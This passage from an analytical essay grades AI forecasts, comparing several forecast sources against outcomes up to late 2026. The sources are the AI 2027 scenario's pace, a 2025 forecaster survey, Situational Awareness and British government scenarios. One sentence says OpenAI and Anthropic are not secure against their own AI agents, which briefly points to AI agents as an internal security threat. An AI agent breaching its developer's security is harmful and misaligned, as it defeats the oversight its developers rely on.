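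But revenue and user numbers don't show how unevenly people use AI. The median ChatGPT user sent 36 messages a month in 2025, up from 14 in 2023, and the most active tenth of users sent 63% of all messages, according to Epoch AI's usage data. In mid-2026, agents at OpenAI were working more hours than the researchers, while Korinek and colleagues put AI's share of all American work tasks at 1.4%. OpenAI's researchers have access to stronger models than the public, but a gap this large must also reflect differences in the work and in how organisations use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits the economy as a whole much better than the laboratories, which can automate their own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt AI.

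Slow adoption could still have a large effect. Anthropic's researchers expect major changes even if AI stops improving but keeps spreading. They think such a stall is unlikely, though an AI developer could be expected to say so.

### What to watch for by 2028

Readers can compare actual adoption with the Anthropic Institute's economic scenarios. If AI's share of American work grew at a steady rate from 1.4% in mid-2026 to the level each scenario assumes for 2030, it would be about 2.5% by mid-2028 in the modest scenario, 5% in the substantial one and 8% in the extreme one.

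| Possible cause | Scenarios that rely on it | Evidence for it by 2028 | Evidence against it by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limits | Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Progress Slows | New chip supply takes far longer than nine months to double, and time horizons slow too | A training run of about 10²⁸ FLOP, which is on course for 2 × 10²⁹ in 2030 |
| Automated research | Take-Off, Progress Accelerates, *AI 2027* | Models improve faster each year without faster growth in compute | AI does nearly all the coding, but models improve no faster |
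| Slow adoption | Slow Burn, Co-Pilot Economy | AI does about 2.5% of American work even though it can reliably complete day-long tasks | AI does 8% or more, including in medicine and finance |

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a chance of over 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If that happened, it would settle much of the argument about automated research, though it would still matter whether the successor arrived sooner than one trained by people.

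Slow adoption could also look like a limit on chip supply. If firms buy less AI than investors expect, developers will order fewer chips, and compute growth will slow even though factories could make more. The price of renting AI chips would help distinguish the two, since it should rise if chips are scarce and fall if demand is weak.

Automated research could hide a compute limit in the same way. By Greenblatt's formula, if compute growth fell from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, AI would have to raise researchers' productivity by an extra 76% a year to keep progress at the same pace. A steady trend in 2028 could therefore be the result of a chip shortage and rapid automation cancelling each other out.

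## How earlier forecasts and scenarios have fared

Some forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to check. The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* twice, and a survey at the start of 2025 asked hundreds of people for forecasts about that year. Key-factor scenarios are harder to check, but the British government has already replaced one set, and part of the new set was out of date by late 2026.

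### AI 2027 at about three-quarters speed

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) came out in February and covers the part of the story set in 2025. It gives each measure a pace multiplier, which is 1 if reality keeps up with the story and 0.5 if reality moves half as fast. In effect,

pace = time the story takes to reach a level / time reality takes to reach it

OpenAI's valuation rose more slowly than valuations in the *AI 2027* scenario. It was $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025 and reached $500 billion in October. Valuations in the scenario reach $500 billion in June, two or three months after it appeared, so the actual pace was about 0.4 times the scenario's.

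| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Averaging the results by category gave a pace of 58–66%, which the project summarised as roughly 65%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean pace was 75% and the median was 84%. The project preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which it considers less informative than what AI can do. That choice is reasonable, but it lowered the headline figure by 10 to 20 points.

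Some multipliers also depend on which version of the prediction is used. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the team originally published, which contained an error.

The speed-up that AI gives to AI research came out at just 17%, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate for early 2025. By the end of that year, the speed-up had only reached the level at which the scenario began, so most of its growth counted as catching up in the multiplier.

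Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the predictions a second time in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and put the pace at 70–90%. The AI Futures Project uses 75% for its own calculations. Part of the rise from 65% may come from the team dropping older predictions, including one for SWE-bench, where the actual score had fallen well short.

Revenue was far ahead of the story by then. The story's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The story was less accurate on politics. In its section for mid-2026, China merges its AI projects and prioritizes computing power, but the team found no sign of this. OpenBrain, in the story, can protect itself against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. The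 team doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic have reached that standard, since neither is secure against its own AI agents.

The largest error was in the forecast of public concern, which was measured by a survey that showed no increase. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one reader argued that this was a real failure, because most of the public ignored or dismissed the break-in at Hugging Face. The team replied that public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves, so perhaps the measure shouldn't count towards the pace. Both points seem right, because the error counts against the scenario but isn't evidence about when advanced AI will arrive.

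### Turning a pace into a date

The AI Futures Project converts the pace into a date by stretching the story's calendar from its starting point:

new date = April 2025 + (date in the story − April 2025) / pace

| Pace | Automated coder (start of 2027 in the story) | Superintelligence (end of 2027 in the story) |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | End of July 2027 | End of November 2028 |
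| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

Progress slower than in the scenario does not necessarily mean the forecast failed, because the writers' median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates. At 75% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would arrive in late 2028, close to what Kokotajlo expected when the scenario was published.

The calculation assumes that the pace will stay constant, but there is little reason to think it will. In February, the project allowed for slower growth in compute and in the number of researchers, which moved the 65% dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The story also relies on progress accelerating. METR's measurements in February were matching a model run that reaches an 80% time horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, at the end of 2026. In the spring, METR measured just over three hours. Even if that doubled every four months, it would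 be about 12 hours at the end of December, a tenth of the model's figure.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, was more favorable than the team's own assessment. It judged that everything the scenario predicted by August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and described the delay as weeks. But the scenario began in April, so five months of predicted events took six months to happen. That is about 83% of the predicted pace, a larger delay than "weeks" suggests.

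Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the same scenario against the same evidence, but their forecasts still differ. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

The AI Digest ran the survey for 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Most of the 421 forecasters had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. As a group, they were therefore more optimistic about AI progress than almost any other.

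| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
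| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and the two on RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Some of the FrontierMath accuracy was luck. People who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model guessed too low, those who answered afterwards guessed too high, and the errors cancelled out. (The starting values above for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include o3.)

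Some forecasters ignored the trend in Cybench scores because the tasks looked hard. Others expected developers to hide high scores because these might draw attention to the dangers of their models. Neither argument made the forecasts more accurate.

Revenue forecasts can be compared directly with simple extrapolation. Many forecasters seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and Epoch AI puts the true value at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, a little better than the median forecast but still far too low. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, so extrapolation would have worked only for someone who knew that growth was about to speed up.

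The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise each of three official risk ratings, all of which later rose. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The forecasters doubted that AI could help people with only basic training to make such weapons.

A standard way to score these forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. The three forecasts score 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so the forecasts did slightly worse than that even though two of the three were on the right side of 50%. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters by.

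Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern | 73% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Revenue | 58% |

Forecasters judged their own uncertainty fairly well on benchmarks but much worse on revenue. Epoch AI suggests that they had less to extrapolate from because good data on AI's real-world effects were scarcer.

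### Forecasts for 2026 look too slow

The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project are repeating the survey for 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists topics including benchmark scores, revenue, the speed-up from AI and public opinion. The final results aren't available yet because the questions are about the end of December, but several other forecasts for that date have already proved wrong.

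In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of 2026. The starting point on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. METR's result of just over three hours on 8 May exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with almost eight months left in the year.

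The experts' too-low forecasts are consistent with extending the long-run average, which also made the OECD's curves too low. From 1.5 hours, a doubling time of seven months gives about 3.4 hours at the end of December, almost exactly what the experts forecast. A doubling time of four months gives 6.4 hours. Todd, who was also on the panel, had forecast 6 hours the previous year, and that forecast still seemed on track in October. He says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace of 2024 would last, and that many of his own early forecasts fell halfway between the two trends.

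Todd's worst errors were in mathematics. He expected the top FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

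Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* already put the total at $100 billion that August.

Even forecasters with good records were too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published new forecasts in mid-January 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that her time-horizon forecast already looked too low by early March. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. By the summer she thought this prediction had clearly failed, though on closer inspection the result was more ambiguous.

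These early gradings somewhat exaggerate how often forecasts were too low. A forecast of 3.4 hours by December can be proved too low as soon as AI reaches four hours, but a forecast of 20 hours can't be proved too high until the year ends. Anyone who grades forecasts before the deadline will therefore find more that were too low than too high. Todd expects that his revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion across the leading companies, may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. There is strong evidence that forecasters underestimated benchmarks and revenue, but not that they underestimated everything AI might affect.

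### *Situational Awareness* after two years

In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which he extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that artificial general intelligence was strikingly plausible by 2027. Its main predictions are for different dates.

| Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates at knowledge work by 2025–26 | Right on many benchmarks, less clear in actual jobs |
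| Training compute and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | Roughly right, with compute growing slightly faster |
| Spending on AI heads towards a trillion dollars | Right, and ahead of schedule |
| Open models fade as American companies protect their methods | Wrong so far |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | A year left |
| The US government starts its own project to build general AI by 2027–28 | Not yet due |
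| AI research speeds itself up in 2027–29, then superintelligence | Too early to judge |

The essay was right mostly about inputs, which have followed long, steady trends. It was most clearly wrong about competition. The AI Futures Project estimates that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones, and China leads the world in open models.

The essay's advice to treat AI companies' methods as national secrets depends on secrecy producing a lasting lead. The best models are still closed, but if a rival can release a similar one within a year, secrecy gives a lead of only months. The policy advice therefore relied on both the essay's most accurate forecast, how much AI would grow, and its least accurate, who would have it.

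### How Britain revised its slowest future

In 2026, the Government Office for Science reviewed which parts of its 2023 scenarios were still usable and rewrote all five. The two scenarios with the lowest capability offer the clearest comparison.

| | AI Disappoints (2023) | Slow Burn (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI in 2030 | Somewhat better than in the early 2020s | Writes nearly all code and beats experts where a computer can check the work |
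| Investors | Disappointed and looking for the next big thing | Hit by a market fall in 2028 that has mostly reversed |
| Capability score | 1 | 1 |
| Access or distribution | 1 | 3 |
| Safety or security | 4 | 4 |
| Use or adoption | 2 | 1 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 3 |

The new scenario has the same capability score as its 2023 counterpart but describes a very different AI. The 2023 scenario in which AI simply disappoints is gone, apparently because it had come to look too unlikely. The new title, which refers to a slow burn, fits that change because it implies that AI is still progressing.

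The two sets look more similar than they are because the scale changed between them. Officials raised the standard, so average capability scores fell from 3.6 in 2023 to 2.6 in 2026, even though they had not become less impressed by AI. Only the descriptions are a sound basis for comparing the sets.

Assumptions about AI capabilities and market concentration also changed. In the Government Office for Science's 2023 scenario about job losses, AI Disrupts the Workforce, technology companies deploy narrow systems, each built for a limited range of work. In the 2026 equivalent, Transformation Economy, general systems can do most of a remote worker's tasks. The 2023 report also predicted that a few large companies would dominate for the next few years, with a greater chance of a shift later. The 2026 report predicts that the frontier will stay highly concentrated towards 2030.

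The 2023 writers warned that parts of their work might soon become dated. Parts of it did in less than three years, and one claim in the new set was dated after about four months.

### The slowest British story and the autumn of 2026

In June 2026, the office published two scenarios in which progress slows. In both, AI in 2030 remains "limited at producing novel insights". AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem that September, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics, as Todd reports. Proofs of more famous problems followed in November and December.

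The best defence of the scenarios is that mathematics is a special case. They already allow for AI outperforming experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, and software can check a formal proof. AI could therefore excel at proofs and still contribute nothing new to history, management or most of biology.

That defence works for the scenarios as a whole but not for the sentence. A proof that solves a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for decades contains a new idea, even if it is easy to check. At the low end of the capability scale, AI supports discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself, and this also now looks wrong for mathematics.

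The other limits in Slow Burn have held up better. In that scenario, AI struggles with open-ended tasks, strategy, negotiation and value judgements, and METR found in its November tests that models were weak at some work of this kind. A revised scenario could have AI in 2030 solving very hard problems that people give it, provided the answers can be reliably checked, but choosing poorly which problems matter. Because few firms make money from proving theorems, the scenario's economic story would remain almost unchanged.

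A single capability score can't describe this corrected scenario. In mathematics, AI in late 2026 already resembles Take-Off, in which decades of breakthroughs arrive in a few years, but in judgement it is much closer to Slow Burn. Officials who use the scenarios would do better to rate mathematics and judgement separately, much as the OECD does with its nine indicators.

### Why the records are hard to compare

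The records measure different things. *AI 2027* has a pace, the survey has errors and ranges, and the British scenarios have none of these. A scenario without a probability clearly fails only if events rule it out, as they did AI Disappoints. Even that may not count against the set, because its writers never said the scenario was likely.

Simple hit rates have a different weakness, which is that they don't account for how hard the questions were. Someone who predicted only that chips would get faster could score 100%. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half marks for the partial hits, but the rate alone doesn't show whether the record is good.

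Most of these grades also come from the forecasters themselves, who haven't obviously been generous. The AI Futures Project's 65% was harsher than the outside check, and Todd lists his own worst misses. But people who grade themselves choose which predictions to include and how to combine them, and those choices changed the grade for *AI 2027* by up to 20 points. They can also change their standards. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The revision may well be right, but it brings the forecast date closer without any change in the trend.

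The most important limit is that a single year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle what the scores mean. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as people who expected them later. Epoch AI explains this well by noting that Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects general AI to take decades, disagree less about future benchmark scores than about what those scores mean.

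Such a year should change people's minds only a little, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI research will speed itself up dramatically before 2030. Suppose also that benchmark gains like those of 2025 have an 80% chance of happening if that speed-up is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't. Seeing those gains should raise the person's estimate from 50% to only 57%, because 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57.

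None of the gradings covers the later, decisive steps in *AI 2027* and Transformation Economy, which would be far more informative. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from writing code to choosing the right experiments, and in Transformation Economy, firms automate most remote work from 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may eventually provide a fairer comparison, since experts, superforecasters and the public all answer the same questions, some of which run to 2030.
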